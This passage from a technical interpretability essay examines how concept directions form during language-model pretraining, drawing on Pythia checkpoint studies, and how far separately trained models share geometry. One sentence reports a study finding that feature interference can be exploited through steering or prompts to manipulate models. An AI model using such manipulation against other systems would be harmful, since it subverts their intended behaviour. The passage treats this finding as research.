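The arguments for shared directions are about what happens during training, but most of the evidence so far comes from finished models. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, allow a more direct test. If directions form by accumulation, a concept's direction should become clearer as more updates involve it, regardless of when those updates happen. If early accidents fix the direction, it should settle in a short phase near the start and hardly respond to later text. Directions would turn more slowly as training goes on in both cases, so a slowdown wouldn't be evidence for one explanation over the other.

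Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints from each training run of 143,000 steps.

### Features that appear around step 1,000

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of many checkpoints at once. For a given piece of text, a feature has one strength shared by all the checkpoints, but it has a separate direction at each checkpoint. The length of that direction shows how strongly the feature is present there. They applied it to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints.

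Some features already existed in the random starting network, dipped around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Some of these appeared abruptly and others grew gradually. Once formed, most were present at over 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed then and lasted this long survived almost to the end of training.

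Each feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly at right angles to its direction after. The directions then turned more slowly, and at the end of training they still had a notable cosine similarity with those just after step 1,000.

Pure accumulation predicts a smaller change at step 1,000 than the one observed. With the lean of 0.05 from the earlier table, a writer's direction after 1,000 updates has a cosine of 0.88 with its direction after 500, because the later sum contains the earlier one. The learning rate was still rising, which would lower this figure. But these features barely existed before step 1,000, so their early directions may be mostly noise. If so, the result shows when the directions formed, not that training replaced one direction with another. The later persistence is consistent with both early lock-in and accumulation.

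New features kept forming long after this phase, so they are not all set in a single early period. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while features for continuing repeated sequences mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Among 100 features from Pythia-160M, more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, also found thresholds in training time for features in several subject areas.

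A feature's meaning can also change. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that features in Pythia-1B went from detecting specific tokens to detecting abstract groups, such as nouns derived from verbs, even after accuracy on the task had stopped improving. This is evidence against a strong form of lock-in, in which later training doesn't change a concept once the model can use it.

None of these studies distinguishes the components that write a direction from those that read it. A crosscoder describes the whole residual stream at one layer, so it would find a single "basketball" feature whether one group of neurons wrote it or ten groups wrote it in the same direction.

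### Output embeddings that lag behind

Training also changes the output embedding, which the accumulation argument treats as a fixed target. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output embeddings of three Pythia models with a crosscoder trained on the weights. The embeddings reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, about when Ge and colleagues' features appeared. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier could recognise 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the output embeddings alone. Its median accuracy rose from 50% at the start of training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories had become recognisable by step 1,000.

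After "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb should be "are", because "keys" is plural. By step 512 of training, a linear probe could tell from Pythia-6.9B's final stream whether the subject was singular or plural, with almost no errors. Choosing between "is" and "are" with the model's own output embeddings was still no better than chance, and the same was true with the output embeddings from every other intermediate checkpoint. The final stream encoded whether the subject was singular or plural along a direction that the difference between the two words' embeddings didn't yet match.

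This result is a problem for the simplest version of the accumulation argument. If a lean towards the output embeddings created the direction for grammatical number, the direction should match them from early on. Here the information about number appeared before the match did. This fits better with the earlier point that the stream and the output embeddings move towards each other. The result doesn't show that circuits already shared a direction, because a probe can succeed even if they don't.

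He and colleagues then tested whether the learning speed of the output embeddings affects when features form. They trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of those embeddings. The median feature of the embeddings peaked at step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 at the normal rate, and step 32 at four times the normal rate. With faster embeddings, the model's predictions also caught up sooner with what a probe could read. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Each condition had only one run, but causal evidence about timing is rare.

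Some evidence also suggests that directions settle early. He and colleagues took Pythia-1B's final stream at step 1,000 and scored it with the finished model's output embeddings, which raised accuracy on the verb task from 80% to 92.5%. When they first rotated the finished embeddings to match the early ones as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 57%, so the improvement depends on coordinates that the early stream and the finished embeddings share. The stream's direction for grammatical number therefore seems to have been partly in place with more than 99% of training left.

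Several results suggest that the directions form around step 1,000, including Ruscio and Thompson's finding that gradients aligned most with the output embeddings then. But these results all come from Pythia, whose learning rate stopped rising at step 1,430, so the timing could reflect the learning-rate schedule. Halving this warm-up period in the 31-million-parameter model didn't change when the embedding features peaked, so the schedule may not be the cause. In OLMo-2-7B, which is from a different model family, the output embeddings changed most between 1% and 3% of the way through the main training phase, but that peak wasn't statistically distinguishable from chance.

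### Where the gradients concentrate

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, come closer to testing accumulation, because they measured gradients. They trained linear probes for 12 properties, such as part of speech and type of named entity, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The probe's weights define a small subspace for each property. They then took the gradients of the loss with respect to the residual stream and calculated what share of their squared length lay in that subspace.

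For example, the part-of-speech subspace has 15 dimensions. In Pythia-410M's 1,024-dimensional stream, a random subspace of that size would contain about 1.5% of the squared length. If the part-of-speech subspace contains 6%, the concentration is fourfold, or 2 on the logarithmic scale that Wang and colleagues use. They compute the same score for a probe trained on random labels for each word, subtract it from the first score, and call the difference Concept Energy.

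Concept Energy was close to zero for most properties during the first 32 steps. For part of speech and most of the other labelled categories, it peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. Its first clear peak came before the probe improved fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. So the gradients usually concentrated on a concept's subspace before the concept became much easier to decode, as accumulation would predict.

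This order depends on using the first peak. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point when half of the total Concept Energy had built up, that point came first for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model. Around 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some rose again long after the probe had stopped improving. The loss therefore stays sensitive to these directions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the first phase matters.

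A more basic limitation is that Concept Energy squares the gradients, so it counts a push along a direction the same as a push against it. A thousand gradients that cancel out can have the same Concept Energy as a thousand that add up. Constructive interference requires gradients to add up, and testing whether they do would mean averaging them before squaring.

### How often two terms must occur together

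If directions build up over many updates, frequent concepts should get clear directions before rare ones. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested a version of this for relations between concepts. For "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from a vector s at "Miles Davis" to a final vector o that produces "trumpet". A relation is linear if one matrix W and one constant vector b give

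o ≈ Ws + b

for every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated W by averaging the Jacobian over eight examples, much as the J-lens averages it over general text. To test it, they used the linear map to edit the vector for one musician and checked whether the model now named another musician's instrument.

They did this for 24 relations and counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. They classed a relation as linear if these edits worked over 90% of the time. On average, relations became linear once their subject-object pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B.

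The most informative comparison used eight checkpoints of the OLMo models, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. The threshold was about the same at every checkpoint, so linearity depended on how often the subject and object had occurred together, not on how long the model had trained. The success of the edits also correlated more strongly with how often the pair occurred together (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurred. A model could answer correctly without representing the relation linearly. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star with 84% accuracy, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Those pairs had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

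This finding favours accumulation more clearly than any other from pretraining. In the earlier model of accumulating updates, reaching a cosine of 0.71 would take a lean of about 0.03 after 1,000 updates, or about 0.016 after 4,000. That comparison is loose, because Merullo and colleagues didn't measure cosines and one occurrence isn't one update. They also didn't change the training data, so frequent relations may differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency.

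A linear relation also differs from a shared direction. The model could have had a settled direction for "trumpet" long before it learned to reach that direction linearly from "Miles Davis". The study's earliest checkpoint came about 2% of the way through training, after the phase in which most of Pythia's features began to form. The study shows that relations can become linear late in training, but it can't show whether they do so by connecting directions that formed early.

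### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) explains why some concepts should form earlier in training than others. The explanation starts from a matrix that records which words ever follow which contexts. In the small example below, 1 means that the word can come next.

| Next word | "She plays" | "He lives in" | "Dunks are part of" | "Home runs are part of" |
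|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| baseball | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicago | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boston | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After each column's average is subtracted, the singular value decomposition splits the matrix into separate patterns. Each pattern contrasts some words with others, and its singular value σ measures its strength. This matrix has two patterns. One contrasts the sports with the cities and has σ = √2.5, or about 1.58. The other contrasts basketball with baseball and has σ = 1. No pattern separates Chicago from Boston because no context distinguishes them.

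Suppose a model learns one vector per word and one per context, and gradient descent fits their inner products to this matrix. If a pattern starts with a small strength s₀, its strength at time t is

σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1)e^(−2σt))

The table shows how much of each pattern the model has learned when s₀ is 0.001.

| Time | Sports against cities | Basketball against baseball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
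| 2 | 26% | 5% |
| 3 | 89% | 29% |
| 4 | 99% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

A pattern's strength stays close to zero for a while and then rises quickly. As the starting weights get smaller, the time of that rise becomes proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the pattern's singular value, so the model learns patterns with larger σ first.

"Basketball" is a combination of the patterns rather than one of them, so its direction turns as the model learns. At time 2, the output embeddings of "basketball" and "baseball" are 53 degrees apart, because the model mostly treats both as sports. By the end they are 97 degrees apart and "basketball" has turned by 22 degrees, while the axes for the two patterns haven't moved. Some of the slow turning that Ge and colleagues observed could have the same cause.

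Broad distinctions come first only because more contexts usually support them. If each sport had nine different contexts instead of just the one about dunks or home runs, the contrast between the sports would have σ = 3, while the contrast between sports and cities would have σ = 2.55. The model would then learn to distinguish basketball from baseball first. Repeating the same contexts wouldn't have this effect, because the matrix records only whether a word ever follows a context.

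Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the predicted order in a two-layer transformer trained on sentences about organisms. The model separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned most of the finer categories between the 40th and the 200th. Zhao reports in *The implicit geometry of language* that giving rare classes more weight in the loss makes a model learn their features sooner.

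The formula assumes a squared error instead of the usual next-token loss, and at least as many dimensions as words. It also treats each context's vector as freely adjustable, so it has no circuits that would need to share a direction. The theory combines accumulation with a harmless kind of lock-in. The data determine the angles between words and how quickly the patterns grow, while the starting weights determine where the whole arrangement lies in the space.

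### The J-space before post-training

Companies pretrain a "base" model to predict the next token, then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude's base model already has the J-space and uses it. Next-token prediction is therefore enough to produce the J-space, as both of Nanda's arguments require.

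Post-training seems mainly to change which concepts appear in it. In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and that the pain is gone. While reading that sentence, the post-trained model has "unsafe" and "dangerous" among its top J-lens tokens. The base model has "pain", "now" and "feels", whether the dose is dangerous or normal.

A base model is the end product of pretraining, so this comparison doesn't support either the view that the directions accumulate over training or the view that they lock in early. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how much earlier the J-space emerges, whether it emerges gradually or abruptly, or how it depends on model size.

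As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published J-lenses fitted at successive pretraining checkpoints. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It fits a lens to the base version of Olmo-3-7B and uses it, without refitting, to examine three later stages of post-training. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) uses the J-lens on finished models, including the base version of Gemma-3-12B.

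The older logit lens is easier to apply to checkpoints, because it needs no fitting. *LensLapse* (2026), a browser tool that does this, covers 38 Pythia checkpoints. On the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", "Tokyo" was Pythia-70M's top token at only 10 of them. It lost that position for most of steps 12,000 to 56,000 and had a probability of 8% at the end. So a model can learn a fact, mostly lose it, and partly recover it. But these readings come from the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, so they can't show whether the direction for "Tokyo" changed or only how strongly the model wrote it.

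### Following one concept through training

Researchers still need to track the components that write a concept's direction, the components that read it, and the concept's output embedding through the same training run. Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so they would probably have to train a small model themselves and save checkpoints often.

At each checkpoint, they would run the direct test proposed earlier, which adds up what the model writes for "basketball" separately for texts about Jordan and texts about LeBron. They would need to fit a new J-lens each time, because an old one would miss any turning in the later layers. Repeating the test for common and rare concepts, and subtracting any rotation of the stream as a whole, would make it possible to separate several explanations:

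- If accumulation towards the output embedding creates the agreement, both sums should approach that embedding before they closely resemble each other. Common concepts should get there sooner than rare ones.
- If writers and readers mainly train each other, the two sums could agree while both are still far from the output embedding.
- If early accidents decide the direction, its position soon after it forms should predict its final position, even when later texts use the concept in quite different ways.

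An intervention would be even more convincing, such as removing every text about LeBron James from the first half of training. If his neurons then quickly adopt the direction that Jordan's neurons already use, the existing readers are probably shaping their direction. One could also apply the earlier rotation experiment to this concept alone, rotating the "basketball" direction in all its writers and readers partway through training and checking whether it drifts back.

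## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same directions

Training a model again with a new seed starts its weights from different random values, so it learns a direction for "basketball" from scratch. If models trained from many seeds end up with the same arrangement of concepts, the training text and method probably determine that arrangement. A different arrangement for every seed would mean that chance differences early in training matter more.

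Two models can agree in at least four ways:

| Agreement on | What it means for "basketball" | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Its vector has the same entries in both models | Cosine between the two vectors |
| Geometry | It has the same angles and distances to other concepts | Rotation fit (orthogonal Procrustes), kernel alignment |
| Features | Both models have a basketball feature that is active on the same texts | Matching of dictionary directions, or of activity |
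| Circuits | Corresponding heads and neurons write and read it | Comparison of components and of the effects of removing them |

By the rotation argument, there is no reason to expect models trained from different random seeds to use the same coordinates. Two models could also share features but not geometry. For example, both could have directions for "basketball" and "Chicago", but these could be 90 degrees apart in one model and 60 in the other.

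Circuits are the hardest to compare, because attention heads have no common order across models and one model can contain many circuits for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training text. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper made these comparisons only within single models, but they suggest that models trained from different seeds may do the same computation even if their circuits look different. Makou and colleagues also cite earlier work that found consistent circuits for the "Mary and John" task across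 several sizes of Pythia.

### Fitting a rotation

Suppose model A represents "basketball" as (1, 0) and "Chicago" as (0, 1), while model B represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The two models represent each word in different directions, with a cosine of 0 between them, but rotating both of A's vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise gives B's.

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the best such rotation (or reflection). If the rows of X_A and X_B are the two models' vectors for the same inputs, it looks for the matrix R that minimises the length of X_A R − X_B. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

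X_AᵀX_B = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

In the example, X_AᵀX_B has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This is already a rotation, so R is the same matrix. We then test R on a word that the fit didn't use. If model A has "baseball" at (0.8, 0.6), R predicts that model B has it at (−0.6, 0.8). With few inputs and many dimensions, some rotation will often fit well by chance, so a good fit means little without this kind of test.

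A rotation can't change the angle between two directions. If a third model has "basketball" at (0, 1) and "Chicago" at (−0.6, 0.8), only 37 degrees apart, the best rotation from model A misses each by 27 degrees.

Other measures require no fitting. Some start with a table, for each model, of the inner products between its representations of every pair of inputs. Rotating the representations doesn't change this table. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the averages from both models' tables, then calculates the cosine between them as if each were one long vector. Mutual nearest neighbours is a less demanding measure. It finds the k inputs closest to each input in each model and calculates the fraction that the two models share. The exact distances don't matter as long as the same inputs are closest.

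### Nine seeds of Pythia-70m

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fitted rotations between nine versions of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. Each model has six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and used it to reconstruct the others' activations at seven points in the stream. McCann scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always giving the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

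The autoencoder's average scores on other seeds ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 without a rotation. McCann then fitted one rotation for each pair of seeds at each point, using a single batch of text, and applied the same autoencoder to the rotated activations. The scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotations themselves looked random. The distance between a rotation R and the identity matrix I satisfies

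‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 × (sum of R's diagonal entries)

The diagonal entries of a random rotation sum to nearly zero, so for d = 512 R's distance from the identity should be about √1024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99. R's eigenvalues were also spread around the unit circle, as they would be for a random rotation. A reordering of the coordinates could produce both results, since shifting every coordinate along by one place would give a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread eigenvalues. But McCann also found that the closest reordering matched R hardly better than the identity did, which rules out this explanation.

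This result matches the rotation argument's prediction. It also suggests that the special axes created by the Adam optimiser don't give models trained from different seeds a common frame. If even five of the 512 axes had stayed fixed, with the rest rotated at random, the distance would have been about 31.84, but 80% of the measured distances lay between 31.94 and 32.03.

The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence that the seeds share individual features than they appear. McCann ran the same test on a two-layer model with 104,448 parameters that checks sequences of brackets. The autoencoder scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, almost as high as the 0.98 to 0.99 it scored on rotated activations from other seeds. A rotation that only lined up the main axes of variation could therefore produce a high score even if the features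 didn't match.

A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both seeds. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. With the rotation, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. The rotation therefore recovers a substantial part of the features' behaviour, but far from all of it.

One of McCann's measurements is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When he trained a separate autoencoder on each seed, most features had a close match in the other seed's dictionary, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. If the streams differ by a random rotation, the dictionaries should too, and a feature's best match among 4,096 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders match while the encoders read from a rotated frame,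 but rotating the stream should also rotate the decoders' directions. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random vectors, and many of those vectors barely moved during training.

McCann also concludes that steering vectors transfer between seeds after the same rotation, but the Pythia experiments tested only unrotated vectors. Those for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original seed's. That is a reason to rotate the vectors first, but it doesn't show that rotated vectors have the intended effect.

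Circuits matched less closely. In the bracket model, McCann compared seeds that shared their input and output weights. After alignment, three of the four other seeds gave nearly the same outputs as the first. But the effects of removing each of ten components in the first seed correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in the others.

The same method can measure how far a model's directions rotate during training. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single Pythia-70m run, the best rotation at layer 3 had a distance of 16.81 from the identity. By the formula above, the cosine between an average direction's earlier and later positions was about 0.72. This result covers only one layer of one run, but it fits Ge and colleagues' finding that directions keep rotating slowly after they form.

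All of this evidence comes from one independent researcher and from very small models, though the fit takes little enough compute to repeat on any pair of open models. McCann cites one result from models of different sizes. Alan Chen and co-authors (2025) transferred sparse autoencoders between the models with affine maps, which can stretch and shift the space as well as rotate it.

### What equal predictions guarantee

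A theorem explains why the last layers of separately trained models should be related. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) consider any model that, as in Jiang and colleagues' theorem, applies a softmax to the inner products of context vectors f(x) and output embeddings g(y). In a language model, f(x) is the final residual stream.

The log odds between two tokens are again the inner product of f(x) with the difference between their output embeddings. If models A and B make exactly the same predictions, then for any token y and a fixed reference token y₀

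⟨g_A(y) − g_A(y₀), f_A(x)⟩ = ⟨g_B(y) − g_B(y₀), f_B(x)⟩

With d dimensions, d different tokens y give d equations. If the d differences are linearly independent in each model, one can collect them as the columns of invertible matrices L_A and L_B and solve for f_A:

f_A(x) = (L_Aᵀ)⁻¹ L_Bᵀ f_B(x)

The same matrix works for every x, so the two models' final vectors differ only by an invertible linear map. The condition on the differences, called diversity, is easy to meet with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and about a thousand dimensions.

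The theorem doesn't guarantee that two models share the same geometry, because a linear map can stretch as well as rotate. If M maps one model's final vectors to the other's, the inverse transpose of M maps the differences between output embeddings. This preserves the inner products between final vectors and those differences, but not the angles. For example, the stretch in the earlier table raises the cosine between the writer and the output embedding from 0.6 to 0.83. Two models could therefore make identical predictions and still differ in how closely a concept's final direction lines up with its output embedding.

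It also requires exactly equal predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal predictions aren't enough when closeness is measured by KL divergence, which is closely related to the training loss. The paper constructs pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence between them, yet no linear map comes close to relating their final vectors.

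Two models can have a small KL divergence but quite different vectors, because the divergence hardly depends on tokens to which both models give very low probability. Suppose one model gives a wrong token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. This adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence, but it changes the token's log odds by 6.9, and the log odds determine the vectors. Nielsen and colleagues similarly found that image classifiers could perform about equally well but have quite different representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations.

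A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that the conclusion does survive small differences if they are measured between the models' logits. If the average squared difference between their centred logits is small, their final vectors are guaranteed to be close to linearly related. If no token ever gets a probability below τ, this squared difference is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With GPT-2's vocabulary, τ can't exceed 1/50,257, so the factor is at least 23.5 million. The KL bound is therefore useless for real language models unless their predictions are almost identical.

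None of these theorems applies to the middle layers, where the circuits for "basketball" mostly communicate. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, the models' final layers were much closer to being linearly related than their earlier ones. McCann found the lowest agreement between features just before the output, but the two results may be compatible. Roeder's method allowed any linear map between models, while McCann allowed only rotations, so stretches that differ between models would lower McCann's figure but not Roeder's.

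### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge much more widely than this. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks trained with different objectives, data and even types of input approach a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Their best-known evidence came from 1,024 pairs of images and captions. The more capable a language model was, the more the captions it represented as most similar tended to belong to images that a vision model also represented as most similar.

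Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can seem more similar than they are. With a fixed number of inputs, the similarity score CKA between two unrelated sets of vectors rises with the number of dimensions. Also, because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, deeper models have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, set a threshold that the shuffled pairs rarely exceeded, and counted only similarity above it. If the threshold is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

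After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

Whether that is right remains open. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction can remove a real trend, because the threshold for the best match over all layers rises with the number of dimensions the activations effectively use. In the first LLaMA family, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end, larger models still tended to have higher corrected CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement on relations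 from agreement on distances, and looks for shared relations in minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks that connect all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the edges shared by such trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the neighbour test.

The neighbour test is also coarse. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. With few candidates, a car's nearest neighbour in both models may be another car because nothing closer is available. With millions, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model.

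Koepke and colleagues' control comparisons are more relevant to the question of seeds. Pairs of models with the same type of input, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, kept an overlap of 35% to 62% with the larger sets. They also gave six language models detailed captions of images and compared how each model ordered the distances between images of the same class. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.98, even between model families. Language models agree with each other on fine distinctions that they don't share with vision models.

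Some of this agreement may not come from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. One likely reason is that random networks give different tokens nearly perpendicular vectors, so two texts look similar mainly when they share tokens, and that overlap is the same in every model. A high CKA between trained models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same thing, and McCann's comparison of seeds would be stronger if it included untrained models. But tests that require fine distinctions of meaning are harder to pass without training.

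### Translation without paired texts

If two models have the same geometry, one should be able to match their concepts without knowing which vectors belong together. In the example above, model A's cosines are 0.8 between "basketball" and "baseball", 0.6 between "baseball" and "Chicago", and 0 between "basketball" and "Chicago". Given model B's three vectors without labels, one could identify "baseball" as the vector that is close to both others. Of the remaining two, "Chicago" is the one less close to "baseball".

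In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate between the vectors of two models that each turn a whole text into one vector. They used a million texts for each model, with no text in common. The translated vectors had to resemble the target model's real vectors, return to the original when translated back, and preserve the inner products between the vectors of different texts.

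In one case, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones. The correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates 99% of the time with translation, and almost never without it. Vectors from three of the models, all built on the language model BERT, could be matched almost perfectly without translation. These models probably kept common coordinates from BERT's weights, which models initialized separately would not share.

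The method worked less well on text unlike its training data. Translators trained on encyclopedia questions and answers often failed on medical records, where for some pairs of models they found the right vector only about 10% of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) presents a much simpler method that matches or exceeds the accuracy of the original with about 60,000 texts instead of two million. The method groups each model's vectors into clusters, then pairs clusters across the two models when they have the same pattern of similarities to the other clusters in their own model. It uses these pairs to fit a first translation with orthogonal Procrustes, and improves it through further rounds of matching and fitting. The final map is linear and close to a rotation, which suggests that different text encoders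 share much of their geometry.

The same may not hold inside language models. Developers train text encoders to give similar texts similar vectors, so the angles between vectors are part of the training task. In the middle of a language model, angles matter only if they affect later components.

### Overlaps that recur

Superposition forces some unrelated concepts to overlap. If the pairings were accidental, they should differ between models. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, ICLR 2026) looked for pairs of sparse autoencoder features that belong to clearly different subjects but interfere strongly with each other. It reports that this pattern of interference transfers between architectures and training methods, and that steering or prompts can exploit it to manipulate models.

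This goes further than the finding that "basketball" is close to "baseball" in every model, because the overlapping concepts have no obvious connection. Prieto and colleagues' explanation for "December" and "Christmas" could also apply here, if correlations in the training text link concepts that people see as unrelated. Gong and colleagues describe the overlaps as stable associations that models usually fail to identify when asked. If so, the overlaps between even unrelated concepts in superposition are less random than the simplest account assumes.

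### From many models back to one

None of this shows that the circuits in a single model share a direction for "basketball". Suppose that in every model, the neurons for Michael Jordan write "basketball" as one vector and those for LeBron James write it as another at right angles. If the models differ only by a rotation, the Procrustes fit and the match between autoencoder features would both be perfect, even though no model has a canonical direction for "basketball".

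The reverse is also possible. All the circuits within each model could share one "basketball" direction, but the angle between that direction and the "Chicago" direction could be 90 degrees in one model and 37 in another. The models would then have different geometries even though each had canonical directions.

In the writer–reader model without an output embedding, each concept's direction depends on its starting vectors. If every concept's direction formed separately in this way, the angle between "basketball" and "baseball" would be near 90 degrees in every seed, with small random differences. The relations that recur across seeds suggest that training text strongly influences these angles, which fits the theory of Zhao and Thrampoulidis.

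### An angle to compare across seeds

The gradient explanation makes a sharper prediction. If training moves the shared direction for "basketball" towards that word's output embedding, the angle between the two should be similar in every seed. Testing this requires no rotation fit, because the angle is measured within each model.

The average cosine should be clearly above zero, and above the cosine with the embeddings of other sports. A similar angle in every seed isn't enough, because unrelated directions in 512 dimensions also have similar angles across seeds, with cosines typically within about 0.04 of zero. Differences between concepts should also recur across seeds. If "basketball" has a cosine of 0.5 and "Chicago" 0.3 in one seed, "basketball" should usually have the higher cosine in the others.

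Even then, most of the direction could be accidental. In the earlier example with ten writers and ten readers, the random start dominated, and the final cosine with the output embedding was only 0.22. In a 512-dimensional stream, other seeds would give nearly the same cosine, usually between 0.18 and 0.26, but the rest of the direction would differ each time. To test for this, one would remove the part along the output embedding from each seed's direction, rotate one seed to match the other using unrelated concepts, and compare what remains. A match would show that the data determine more than the pull towards the word. Otherwise, the rest of the direction still depends on the random start.

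McCann doesn't report this angle. The tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis described above compare whole activations, and text encoders like those Jha and colleagues translated produce vectors instead of words. Guda's measurements used output embeddings but not the directions of particular concepts. The nine public seeds of Pythia-70m would allow a first test. For each seed and layer, one could average the activations over texts that imply "basketball" without naming it, subtract the average over texts that imply other sports, and calculate the cosine between the result and the matching difference in output embeddings. The sample should include both common and rare words, because the accumulation argument predicts larger cosines for words that appeared more often in training.

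## When a concept used by few circuits keeps its own direction

Nanda's claim covers only concepts that many circuits write and read. In his response in Dehaene and colleagues, he adds that if a circuit reads "basketball" only when one other specific circuit produces it, the two may not use the shared direction. He doesn't argue for this exception, but the writer–reader model from the accumulation argument can explain it.

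### Two pairs that rarely mix

Suppose one writer mostly serves one reader, and a second writer mostly serves a second reader. Training rewards each of these two connections with strength p. It rewards each crossed connection, such as the one from writer 1 to reader 2, with strength ap. If a is 1, all four combinations matter equally, as in the original model. If a is 0, the pairs never work together. Leaving out the output embedding for now, the vectors of the first pair change at the rates

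dw_1/dt = p(r_1 + a r_2)

dr_1/dt = p(w_1 + a w_2)

and the second pair follows the same equations with the numbers exchanged. Adding the two sets of equations shows that whatever the pairs have in common grows exponentially at the rate p(1 + a). Subtracting them shows that the difference between the pairs grows at the rate p(1 − a).

If all four vectors start with length 1 and at right angles to each other, the cosine between each writer and its own reader at time t is tanh(2pt). The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. The cosine between the two writers is tanh(2pt) × tanh(2apt). The table uses p = 1.

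| Cross-use a | Growth rate of common part | Growth rate of difference | Cosine between writers at time 1.5 | Cosine between writers at time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
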